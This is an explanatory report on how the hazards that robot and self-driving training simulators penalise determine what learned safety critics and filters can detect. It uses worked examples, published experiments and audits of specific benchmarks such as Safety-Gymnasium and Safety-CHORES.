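# Who decides what counts as a hazard in training simulators

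## What a simulator, a cost signal and a safety critic are

A training simulator is a computer program in which a robot or a self-driving car practises before it works among people. When the machine does something that its developers want it to avoid, such as hitting a pedestrian or dropping a load, the program returns a penalty. A hazard is a condition or event that can harm people, property or the machine itself. A simulator's hazard list contains every event that it penalises or labels as a failure. People usually choose that list, though sometimes a model does.

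The list still matters after training. Developers can use the simulator to train a safety critic, a learned model that predicts, from a situation and a proposed action, how likely or how near a failure is, and then use the critic to block actions in the real world. Because the critic learns to predict the events on the list, it learns nothing about a danger the list omits unless information about that danger reaches it some other way.

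### Why machines practise danger in simulation

Many robots and driving systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which the machine tries actions and comes to prefer those that score well. The machine discovers what is dangerous by doing it. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of learning for robots and other physical systems, explains that developers move this stage into software because they can stage a slip 1,000 times there and a simulated fall breaks no hardware.

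Driving also takes more experience than anyone could safely gather on real roads. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two driving systems on a digital map of Tartu, Estonia. Each trained for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor, and in that time one gained the equivalent of 57 years of driving experience and the other 630. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, reports nearly 200 million miles of real driving and billions of miles in simulation.

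### Kinds of simulator

A physics simulator computes each next moment from simplified equations that people wrote for motion, contact and friction. MuJoCo, a physics engine used in several of the robot experiments described below, lets solid bodies overlap slightly where they touch, because this keeps the calculation stable. *Physical AI* notes that a simulated part can therefore slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam. Engineers can usually trace such an error to a wrong parameter, a missing mechanism or a solver setting.

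A replay simulator moves every road user except the car in training along a path that sensors recorded on a real street. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses replay on purpose, because its reward compares the car's path with the original driver's, and the comparison would be meaningless if the surrounding traffic changed. The drawback is that other drivers don't brake for the car. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, assembled 2,636 scenes in which a car departs from the recording, and replay produced a collision in 83.46% of them. They selected the scenes for conflict, so the collision rate doesn't apply to ordinary driving, but it does mean that a critic can learn from crashes that a real driver would have prevented. Some simulators therefore use a neural network to control the other vehicles, so that they can yield or stop.

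A learned simulator, or world model, replaces the physics engine with a neural network that predicts what happens next. Waymo's version, built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model Genie 3, generates camera images and lidar (laser range) readings for scenes that a fleet could hardly record in quantity, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. A learned simulator's errors are harder to trace than those of a physics engine because they are spread across the network's weights. *Physical AI* warns that a model trained on demonstrations tends to predict that actions succeed, because demonstrations rarely include failures.

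Developers also combine these kinds. One of Waymo's published examples begins as a replay of a real event and continues with generated images.

### State, action, policy, reward and cost

The learning problem has the same parts in every simulator. The state, s, is the situation at one moment, such as positions, speeds and the colour of a traffic light. The action, a, is what the machine does next. The policy, π, is the learned rule that chooses the action. The reward, r, is a number that measures progress on the task. The cost, c, is a number that the simulator returns at each step to indicate whether a listed hazard has occurred. The sequence of these numbers is the cost signal.

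In *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), simulated robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur a separate cost for touching a pillar, knocking a vase or entering a marked area. (The software calls only the marked areas "hazards", a narrower use of the word than in this report.) Sisask and colleagues instead subtract a collision penalty from the reward itself. The penalty is C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 1. When C is 1, a crash at 10 metres per second reduces the reward by 2 and a crash at standstill reduces it by 1.

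Where reward and cost stay separate, researchers usually write the task as a constrained decision problem, more formally a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ · cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ bᵢ for every cost cᵢ

E is the average over many runs, and Σ is the sum over the time steps t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later events count for less. Each listed hazard can have its own cost cᵢ and its own limit bᵢ. The formulation goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 work, and new benchmarks such as *CRAX* (2026) still use it. A common solution method subtracts a penalty of λ times the excess cost from the reward, and raises λ for as long as the policy exceeds its limit.

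The limit applies to an average. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the run, the limit is 0.01, and there is no discounting. A policy that crashes once in every hundred runs then satisfies the constraint. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main weakness of the formulation and contrasts it with methods that aim for safety at every moment. It also matters for an audit that the costs and limits are inputs to the problem, so a policy can meet every constraint and still do harm that no cᵢ measures.

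### The failure-probability critic

The safety critic in its present form comes from Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*. Others had already trained models to predict collisions for mobile robots. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted a method for any kind of failure, and they started from a practical observation. It is easy to tell that a robot has fallen or has dropped an object, but hard to write down all the postures and movements that lead there. So they gave the algorithm a label for the failure and had it learn the lead-up:

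Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]

I(s) is 1 if the state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action that the policy takes there. Q is 1 if the machine has already failed; otherwise, it is the average value of Q one step later, multiplied by γ. The result is a discounted probability that the machine will fail at some point after taking action a.

As a worked example, a walking robot can be steady, slipping or fallen, and only "fallen" counts as a failure. When steady, it can walk, which always keeps it steady, or run, which makes it slip with probability 0.2. When slipping, it can only brace itself, after which it falls with probability 0.5 and otherwise becomes steady again. Under the policy being evaluated, the robot walks whenever it is steady, and γ is 0.9.

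- Fallen: I = 1, so Q = 1.
- Steady, walk: Q = 0.9 × Q, which only Q = 0 satisfies.
- Slipping, brace: Q = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45.
- Steady, run: Q = 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0) = 0.081.

The true chance that one spell of running ends in a fall is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. The critic's estimate is lower because the fall is two steps ahead and each step multiplies the estimate by 0.9.

Real machines have too many states for a table like this, so a neural network estimates Q. Using recorded steps from the simulator, training compares the network's output with the right-hand side of the equation and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The safety proof in the 2020 paper therefore assumes that the training data cover the states and actions the robot will encounter later.

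A safety filter uses a critic to block or replace actions. With this critic, the filter rejects any action whose Q exceeds a threshold ε. In the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, the policy proposes several actions, the filter discards those above the threshold, and the robot takes one of the rest. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest Q. In the walking example, a threshold of 0.05 forbids running and a threshold of 0.2 allows it. The outcome depends just as much on the discount γ. With γ at 0.5, the value for running drops to 0.025, so the 0.05 threshold allows it too.

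Srinivasan and colleagues compared the same two thresholds in a simulated world where a narrow path runs between two lava pits. At 0.05 the agent took the long way round, and at 0.2 it went between the pits. They also tested a simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster than it had in its first round of training. While learning, it fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. When a simulated robot hand learned to turn a cube, the critic reduced drops, but the policy without the critic became better at the task.

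Some later researchers worked on the critic's caution. Conservative critics are designed to overestimate cost, and *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) confines the overestimate to uncertain or costly situations. Others, including Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, moved the training into learned simulators. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adapts the filter to errors in the learned simulator's predictions.

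### The reachability critic

Nakamura and colleagues used a different kind of critic, which comes from control theory and measures how near the machine will come to failure. It needs a margin function, l(s), that is negative inside the failure set (the states that count as failures) and positive outside it. For collisions the margin is typically a distance. In *CrossSafe* (2026), which trains a critic for two-armed robots, it is the signed distance between the robot and an obstacle. The critic's value, V, is the smallest margin that the machine will ever have if it acts as well as it can from now on. For training, researchers use a discounted version:

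V(s) = (1 − γ) · l(s) + γ · min{ l(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

Here maxₐ picks the best available action, and min keeps the worse of the present margin and the future one. Rao and colleagues credit this version to Fisac and colleagues (2019), who added the discount so that repeated updates settle on a single answer. Some papers, including *λ-Reachability* (2026), reverse the signs, so a positive value means failure. Anyone reading such code has to check which convention it follows.

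A negative V means that the machine will fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, but the sign of V is reliable only when γ is close to 1. For example, a robot 2 metres from a wall and moving too fast to stop has a margin of 2, but its best next state has a value of −1. With γ at 0.9, V is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7, so the critic marks failure as unavoidable. With γ at 0.6, V is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = +0.2, and the critic wrongly marks the state as safe.

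The filter predicts the state that a proposed action would lead to, and lets the action through if the critic's value V for that state is above a threshold. Otherwise a separate safety policy takes over. In theory the threshold can be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it at 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on a real robot arm. They note that a positive threshold allows for numerical errors and delays.

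They also compared the two kinds of critic on one simulated task, in which an arm must lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. Each row covers 50 runs.

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Failure-probability critic, ε = 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Failure-probability critic, ε = 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
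| Reachability critic | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The gap between 22% and 20% is a single run. The clearer difference is that the stricter failure-probability filter stopped the arm from doing its task. The designers of the reachability filter ran the comparison, and it covers only one task, but it shows how strongly the choice of threshold can change a filter's behaviour.

Both kinds of filter depend on the critic's ability to tell safe actions from unsafe ones in the same situation, and recent evidence suggests critics do this poorly. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, trained five critics on simulated robot arms and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.778 to 0.864 at separating dangerous situations from safe ones, but only 0.551 to 0.560 at ranking 16 possible actions in a single situation. A sixth critic, which never saw the action, detected danger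 as well as the best of the others. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training situations offered both safe and unsafe actions, so more varied data might help. When an exact copy of the simulator replaced the critic, the filter raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on the main benchmarks, so the weak part was the critic's prediction.

### Where the definition of failure comes from

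Neither equation determines what counts as a failure. The learning algorithm takes I(s) and l(s) as given. In the walking example, changing I(fallen) from 1 to 0 would make every value 0, so running would pass at any threshold.

Somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. Srinivasan and colleagues include the failure label in the task description, along with the states and the reward. In Nakamura and colleagues' account, a "domain expert" specifies the failure set before any computation starts. Even when they trained the margin function on camera images, people had labelled the failures on the real robot by hand. Low and Kumar (2025) observe in *TRACES* that the simulator usually returns the costs, and that whoever writes those costs must anticipate every possible unsafe behaviour.

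The decisions can look minor. In the block-lifting task, a red block counts as fallen once it leans to within 1 radian, about 57 degrees, of the table. Bolla counts a run as unsafe if the arm pushes a bystander object more than 5 millimetres, presses with more than 200 newtons, hits itself, or tilts a carried object by more than 15 degrees. The tilt limit is 30 degrees on one set of tasks, and all the other limits come from an earlier benchmark. Sisask and colleagues do not penalise crossing a stop line, because their map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs and yield signs are much more common in Tartu.

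## How a hazard missing from the simulator goes missing from the critic

A critic learns from the situations a simulator generates and the costs the simulator assigns to them. It can fail to learn about a hazard in four ways. The simulator cannot represent an absent hazard, because it lacks the object, physics or people involved. An uncosted hazard can happen in the simulator but triggers no cost. An unsampled hazard would trigger a cost but never or almost never happens during training. An unobservable hazard happens and triggers a cost, but the critic's inputs do not reveal it.

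This division is the report's own. Auditors can use it to decide where to look. They can check the simulator's objects and physics for absent hazards, the cost code for uncosted ones, the training logs for unsampled ones, and the list of sensors for unobservable ones.

### One hatch, missing in four ways

In an invented example, a delivery robot is on a pavement where a shopkeeper has left a cellar hatch open. If the robot drives on, it falls in. Its filter uses the failure-probability critic described above, with γ = 0.9. In a simulator that includes the hatch, the robot is still safe at the edge (I = 0) and has failed one step later (Q = 1), so the training target for driving on is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The table gives the target when the hatch is missing.

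| The hatch is | What happens in the simulator when the robot drives on | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The robot rolls over flat pavement | 0 |
| Uncosted | The robot falls in, and the simulator returns no cost | 0 |
| Unsampled | Every hatch in the training runs is shut | None |
| Unobservable | The robot falls in on 1 pass in 200, and the input looks the same every time | 0.0045 on average |

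When the hatch is missing from the simulator, the critic still correctly predicts what the simulator does. Longer training only brings the critic's output closer to 0.

A hazard the simulator doesn't penalise can keep part of its value if it often leads to something the simulator does penalise. Suppose half of all falls into the cellar injure a person one step later, and the simulator penalises injuries. The value of being in the hatch is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the value of driving on is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. If nothing penalised follows the fall, the value stays at 0.

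The critic has no training target for an open hatch that was never sampled, so its output there depends on which sampled situations the hatch resembles. The output may be near 0 if the hole looks like dark paving, or high if it looks like a kerb that the robot has fallen from. Rare events can easily be absent from the training data. If each recorded step has an independent one-in-a-million chance of including an open hatch, a set of 100,000 steps has about a 90% chance of containing none. Some filters, such as the one in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), treat unfamiliar states as unsafe, but the basic critic has no such rule.

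The robot's camera points too high to show the hole, so the critic gets the same input whether the hatch is open or shut, and training pushes its output towards the mean of the targets. If the target is 0.9 for an open hatch and 0 for a shut one, the mean is 0.9 ÷ 200 = 0.0045 when the hatch is open on 1 pass in 200, and 0.045 when it is open on 1 pass in 20. A filter with a threshold of 0.01 would allow every crossing at the lower rate and forbid every crossing at the higher one. Whoever decides how often hatches are open in the simulator therefore also decides whether the filter allows the robot to cross.

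The reachability critic fails in a similar way, but its output can look more reassuring. If the margin is the distance to the nearest person or vehicle, and that distance stays at 3 metres, the critic's value is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 3, or three metres of clearance, even when the robot is over the hatch and about to fall into a cellar.

A hazard can also go missing when people define failure by labelling images. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), a classifier learns from those labels and then supplies the margin in every training target for the critic. If a kind of failure appears in none of the labelled images, the classifier has no examples of it to learn from, and the critic learns from whatever the classifier outputs.

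### How a gap can steer the robot towards harm

When a hazard is missing from the simulator, the filter can steer the robot toward it. Suppose the delivery robot has two ways forward. It can cross the open hatch, which the simulator treated as flat pavement, or it can pass close to some pedestrians. The critic predicts a risk of 0 for the hatch and 0.02 for the pedestrians. With a threshold of 0.01, the filter blocks the route past the pedestrians and allows the one across the hatch.

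If the robot had no filter and chose each route half the time, it would come to harm on 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 51% of trips. With the filter, it falls into the cellar on every trip.

Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Any threshold from 0 up to just below 0.02 allows only the hatch, and a higher one allows both routes and leaves the choice to the policy. The fallback rule of Srinivasan and colleagues, which takes the action with the lowest Q, would also choose the hatch.

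Adding a real hazard to the list can make the outcome worse. If the predicted risk of passing the pedestrians had started at 0.008, the filter would have allowed both routes. Adding a real hazard that raised that risk to 0.02 would have left the robot with only the hatch route. An auditor who asks for another hazard to be included therefore has to check where the robot would go instead.

Training can also lead the policy to such gaps before any filter is involved. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, explain that developers usually train a learned simulator to keep its average prediction error low, while reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores best. A simulator can be 99% accurate and still be wrong about one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They propose training the simulator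 against the policy whose value in the simulator differs most from its value in the real world. In their experiments, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

Their remedy suits hazards that are missing because the simulator predicts the wrong next state, but it does little for hazards that carry no penalty. In most of their analysis, they score the policy with the same known reward in both worlds, so an event that doesn't affect the reward creates no difference to find. Their example of a good simulator leaves out the static on a background television because the static never affects the reward. By the same reasoning, a good simulator could leave out a fall that carries no penalty.

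### The ANYmal D audit

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) measured what happens when a learned simulator has no failures to learn from. The simulator, the Robotic World Model, predicts the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Its developers released their code, one trained model and one 10,000-row recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking. Singh found that the robot never falls in the recording and that a thigh touches the ground in only one row.

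In this simulator, a separate network predicts when an episode ends, and its prediction serves as a failure label. As Singh puts it, an imagined fall "is whatever that predictor says it is". The recording gave the network no example of a fall.

Singh rebuilt the simulator from the recording, trained policies inside three rebuilt versions, and then ran those policies in a conventional physics simulator. In the rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes (about one) ended in a fall. In the physics simulator, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. Yet they had earned higher imagined returns, 3.79 to 5.13, than a policy that Singh trained in the developers' released model, which earned 2.07 and fell in only 10% of its physics episodes.

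The rebuilt simulators also did badly when Singh gave them the true movements leading up to a fall, predicting it within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The released model, trained on far more data, missed all eight of its own policy's falls in this test.

The missing falls were probably not the only cause. The failing policies had also moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the developers' policy did, and the recording covered only about twenty walking commands. A lack of examples also doesn't always produce a low estimate. When Singh rebuilt the model with five prediction heads on the same data, it predicted a fall in every imagined episode by about the seventeenth step.

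Broader data did not fix the problem either. Singh generated 6 million steps in the physics simulator, including movements by weak policies and random motion, and used them to train new simulators from scratch. None of the policies trained in these new simulators could walk. Singh attributes part of the failure to two design mistakes, the way the trainer scaled the robot's state and how briefly it trained, so the result doesn't show that adding failures to the data is useless.

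The audit covers one robot with one trotting gait on flat ground, and nothing ran on hardware. Singh built the physics model by hand and calibrated it on the same recording. With the developers' policy, the robot fell in that model only once in 80 episodes, so the model is unlikely to make the robot fall under every policy.

### Dangers that training covers thinly

The ANYmal D recording contained no falls. An older experiment tested what happens when the danger does occur in training, but only in a limited number of settings. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on small grids, each with one square of lava and one goal, and then gave them a single attempt at new grids. Agents that performed perfectly in training still walked into the lava on some of the new grids, even after training on 1,000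 layouts.

Kenton and colleagues then added a blocker, which used a separate network to recognise catastrophic actions and was an early relative of the safety filter. The blocker reduced the number of catastrophes, and so did averaging the estimates of nine separately trained agents. When trained on more than 100 grids, however, the agent with the blocker solved fewer new grids than the agent without it, possibly because the blocker was too cautious.

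The results were weaker in CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over lava to reach a coin. Combining five agents made no significant difference there. OATML (2019), the Oxford research group behind the study, points out that the character can land in the lava about five steps after jumping and can't change course in mid-air. A blocker trained only on the last step before harm would act too late. The failure-probability critic that Srinivasan and colleagues published a year later deals with this delay by passing the failure label back to earlier steps.

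Lava was the only danger in both training and testing, so these experiments are evidence about unsampled hazards. Kenton and colleagues assumed that the simulator already captured the dangers of the world. A hazard that the simulator left out or did not penalize would have broken that assumption before training began.

A cautious training method can narrow the range of actions the critic learns from. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues describe a robot arm that has to lift an open bag without spilling its contents. In the usual method, the critic learns from the actions of a safety policy, which may never grasp the bag. When the robot is in use, the critic has to judge actions that were probably not in its training data, such as dragging the bag across the table. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues added actions from the task policy to the critic's training, made the margin function smoother, and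 used a filter that adjusts actions gradually. Together, these changes raised the share of safe, successful runs on a real arm from 38% to 80%, but the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra actions.

### Hazards that the sensors do not reveal

More examples don't help when dangerous and harmless situations look alike. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) showed this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. Failure meant heating the wax above 72°C. An infrared camera supplied the labels, so the hazard was on the list and in the training data. One filter received only ordinary colour images, and another received infrared images as well. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time. The colour-only filter failed to prevent overheating 85% of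 the time.

In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows a spill once it has happened, but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also received readings from a touch sensor on the arm's finger made that mistake once.

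An ordinary accuracy figure can hide this problem. A simple classifier using the colour images was correct on 87% of the wax situations, but its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe situations equal weight, was only 62.6%. Guessing would give 50%. With infrared alone, balanced accuracy was 98.3%. An auditor who receives only ordinary accuracy should ask for balanced accuracy.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove that if two states look identical in a filter's inputs, the filter has to treat any given action the same way in both. The sensors may never have captured the difference between the states, or the learned simulator may have discarded it when compressing the images. A second network that works from the original images can recover discarded information, but no network can recover what the sensors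 never captured.

Mootz and colleagues also provide a way to measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse to prevent hazards. They sort recorded situations and actions into cells of similar cases, then count the safe cases that share a cell with at least one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of those safe cases to stop every recorded hazard. For example, if 30 of 100 safe cases share a cell with a hazard, the filter must refuse at least 30% of safe actions.

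They set their filter's threshold using hazards kept out of training, which gives a statistical guarantee that the filter will accept a new hazard with a probability of at most, say, 5%. A 5% limit requires at least 19 held-out hazards. The guarantee applies only if the hazards that the machine meets in use come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Since the held-out set contains only labelled hazards, the guarantee does not cover a hazard that nobody labelled.

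### Why a short list can still cover a great deal

It would be wrong to conclude that a critic can never respond to an object its developers did not think of. Much depends on how they define failure. Compare two labels for the delivery robot:

- Defined by category: I(s) = 1 if the robot touches a pedestrian, a cyclist or a car.
- Defined by outcome: I(s) = 1 if the robot touches anything except the ground it drives on.

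If the robot hits a fallen ladder, the category label is 0 and the outcome label is 1. The outcome label has only one entry, but it covers every solid object in the simulator, whether or not anyone thought to list that object as a hazard.

Training in a simulator helps on a real street only if the machine also recognises obstacles that the simulator did not contain, and drones provide good evidence that it can. In *Back to Newton's Laws*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a drone among randomly placed planes, boxes, spheres and cylinders. The penalty depended on the distance to the nearest point of any obstacle and on how fast the drone was approaching it. The drone's depth camera measured distances but did not identify objects. The drone then flew through real forests at up to 20 metres per second and avoided moving obstacles. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023) describes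 an earlier drone, also trained only in simulation, that flew among derailed trains and collapsed buildings. It also used depth images, which are abstract enough to look much the same in simulation and in reality.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* after training a drone among trees and cylinders that never moved. The drone averaged 7 metres per second over more than 35 metres of real forest. It also completed all 10 real flights past an obstacle moving at 0.5 metres per second. Its success rate was 64% in simulated scenes dense with moving obstacles.

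The drones in these experiments learned policies, but none used a learned safety critic. The drone of Zhang, Lei and colleagues also had a filter that calculated safe accelerations from the nearest point in view, so training alone doesn't explain its success. A critic trained on depth images with the same kind of distance penalty receives the same information, so we can reasonably expect some of the same benefit, though measuring how much would take a separate test.

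Systems that depend on categories handle unfamiliar hazards less well. *LOC* (2025), on three-dimensional perception for driving, notes that models with fixed categories are often overconfident about unknown objects, and that no training set can cover every category. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for objects outside the known categories. Within 1.2 metres, it scored 65.5% on a measure where chance is 50%. If a cost depends on recognising the object first, the critic may never count an unfamiliar object as a danger.

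### Where outcome definitions stop helping

Some harm involves no collision. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) tests robots on tasks such as moving a cup near a laptop or carrying a dripping steak. The comparison methods completed the steak task every time, but only by moving through the hazard zone. A rule against contact would not flag a cup held above a keyboard. Developers can define other harmful outcomes, such as a spill, but only those that someone has thought of.

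The exception for the ground causes a related problem for the delivery robot. A hatch is a hole, so there is no obstacle to touch, and the contact rule might miss the fall if the simulator counts the cellar floor as ground. A better rule would penalise any drop of more than, say, 10 centimetres, which would also cover steps and trenches, but the simulated pavement would still need to have holes in it.

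Defining a hazard by its outcome also fails when the simulator's physics is wrong. A label for falls covers every way of falling, but the rebuilt ANYmal D simulators hardly ever produced a fall. Developers increasingly use video-generating models as learned simulators, and *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in six of them. Its 909 test cases, based on incident reports and safety guidance, each gave the model a starting image and a risky instruction, such as dropping frozen food into hot oil. Several models showed the food cooking quietly, although real oil can spatter violently and catch fire.

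Lai and colleagues let each model make eight attempts at every case and counted the best one. In 23.5% of the cases where the strongest model kept the scene intact and carried out the risky action, it also showed the right consequence at about the right severity. Four of the six models never did. Lai and colleagues warn that planning or learning from such videos could favour risky actions, but they did not train a robot on the videos, so the size of that effect is unknown. A critic's training equation does imply, however, that if the simulated oil never catches fire, no training target will include a penalty for fire.

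Finally, an outcome definition cannot help with an obstacle that the sensors miss or show poorly. When the drone of Zhang, Lei and colleagues failed among moving obstacles, it was mainly because they approached from its blind spots. Obstacles in plain view can also cause failures if their shapes are unfamiliar. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a drone crossed three real obstacle courses without contact in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights. It performed almost as well as in simulation on courses made up mostly of poles, but plants, screens and towers of blocks lowered its success rate. Seventeen flights are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that an auditor should test an "any contact" rule with the least pole-like objects in the operating domain.

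## Writing out the hazards a simulator penalises

An audit begins with a written inventory of what the simulator penalises and what it can produce. It takes four steps:

1. Find every place in the code that returns a cost, sets a failure label or ends a run early. Early endings belong here because they act as penalties. If a robot earns 1 point per step and the run stops at step 100 of 500, the robot loses 400 points even if the cost stayed at 0.
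2. Write down the exact condition behind each trigger, including the objects it applies to, the threshold and its units, and the setting that turns it on.
3. List the objects, people, animals and weather that the simulator can produce, and the physics it computes for them.
4. Count how often each trigger fired in the training logs.

Step 3 shows which hazards are missing from the simulator. Comparing steps 2 and 3 shows which hazards it includes but does not penalise, and step 4 shows which are not sampled. Hazards that cannot be observed need a separate check against the list of sensors.

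The auditor should then test the inventory by causing each event, for example by driving the simulated robot into one object of every type and recording the penalty the simulator returns. This also works when the developer won't release the code.

### Why the paper or manual is not enough

The name a paper gives a trigger can be broader than the condition that sets it off. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a safety test for robots that follow written instructions, uses tilt as a stand-in for spilling. Its main trigger fires when an object the robot is carrying tilts more than 15 degrees from its starting position. A brim-full cup can spill at a smaller angle, and a closed bottle won't spill at any angle. In the released data files, the name of this measurement begins with "wrist_tilt", although it describes the held object, not the robot's wrist.

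The threshold used in a training run can also differ from the one in the paper. *RedVLA* (2026), which stages dangerous situations for the same kind of robot, checks for damage by testing whether the force on an object exceeds 100 newtons by default, but users can change that number. Bolla's limit for pressing too hard was 200 newtons.

A hazard list can shrink when it moves to another simulator. In *OOPSIEVERSE*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues built an add-on for two simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa, that tracks damage to household objects from force, heat and liquid. Heat and liquid damage work only in OmniGibson, which keeps track of temperatures and fluids. RoboCasa has no simulated water, so spilling it on a laptop is not a hazard there.

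### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 with their paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers still use it and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, to compare methods of constrained learning. In both, a "hazard" is a marked circle on the floor that has no physical effect. The simulator penalises the robot only when its centre is inside the circle, so part of its body can overlap the edge without penalty.

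Safety Gym also assigns costs for touching pillars, knocking vases, touching moving blocks called gremlins and pressing the wrong button. By default, the total cost at each step is either 0 or 1, so a robot that hits a vase while standing in a marked circle receives the same cost as one that only stands in the circle.

Each task has its own cost settings. In Safety-Gymnasium's Goal1 task, a robot can knock over a vase without penalty because the vase's cost is turned off, though it is turned on in Goal2. The documentation also lists Safe Velocity tasks, where the cost depends on exceeding a speed limit. An auditor therefore learns very little from "trained in Safety-Gymnasium" without the name of the task. The version matters too, since Ji and colleagues have published 12 releases.

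Nothing in the Goal, Button and Push tasks represents a person, an animal or a liquid. This is reasonable for software used to compare learning algorithms, but a critic trained on these tasks has learned to avoid circles and blocks.

### SafeVLA and Safety-CHORES

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one such model further, with a constraint on the penalties it incurred. They trained it in Safety-CHORES, a set of household tasks in which the robot has to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The houses run in AI2-THOR, a home simulator from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

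Safety-CHORES has five hazard components. Their conditions, taken from the paper's pseudocode and the examples on the *SafeVLA* project page, are narrower than their names in some places and broader in others:

- Corner: the robot gets stuck in a tight space and keeps colliding with what is around it.
- Blind spot: the robot hits an object that it saw earlier but can't see now. An object it never saw does not count.
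- Fragile collection: the robot disturbs an object that stands in a cluster of movable objects. The pseudocode checks how many objects there are and how close together they stand, but not whether they are fragile. A group of cushions could qualify, and a crystal vase standing alone would not.
- Critical point: the robot disturbs an object that was precariously placed. To find such objects, the simulator gives every object a small push in a random direction and sees which ones move too far.
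- Dangerous equipment: the robot touches an object on a list of dangerous items, and the object's state changes.

The condition for dangerous equipment doesn't match its description. Zhang and colleagues write that the robot should avoid any interaction with items such as a lit stovetop, but the pseudocode only checks objects whose state has changed. If the robot rests its arm on a hot stovetop without moving or changing it, the check returns "safe". The list of dangerous items also reflects somebody's judgement. A comment in the pseudocode lists gas, a handsaw, a grenade and an arrow, while the project page lists pushing a cooler across the floor as a violation.

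Each condition is a predicate, meaning a test with a yes-or-no answer. The simulator can judge contact with a handsaw from a single state and action, but judging a falling object takes several steps. If the robot bumps a table at step 40 and a knife drops off it at step 43, the predicate has to cover the whole sequence. Zhang and colleagues assign the penalty to the last step, so learning has to trace it back to the bump. Violations are not weighted by severity. The penalties add up over the run to give the cumulative cost, and training aims to keep its average below a limit, using the λ method described earlier.

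The number of cost components depends on which source an auditor checks. An early version of the paper defined two costs, one for moving objects and one for collisions that could damage the robot. The later version describes five components. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, reused Safety-CHORES and read seven from the simulator: those five, plus "robot" and "object", which match the names of the two original costs. An auditor would need the code for a particular training run to know which components counted in it.

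### People, animals and liquids in Safety-CHORES

The early version of the paper lists protecting humans among its aims, but none of the five conditions involves a person. AI2-THOR's object types are household items and include no people or animals. The houses also draw on a much larger collection of 3D models, and one task involves a duck, but only as an object for the robot to pick up. A critic trained on these costs would therefore have no examples involving people, such as a toddler in the hallway. Zhang and colleagues leave constraints that adapt to human interaction for future work.

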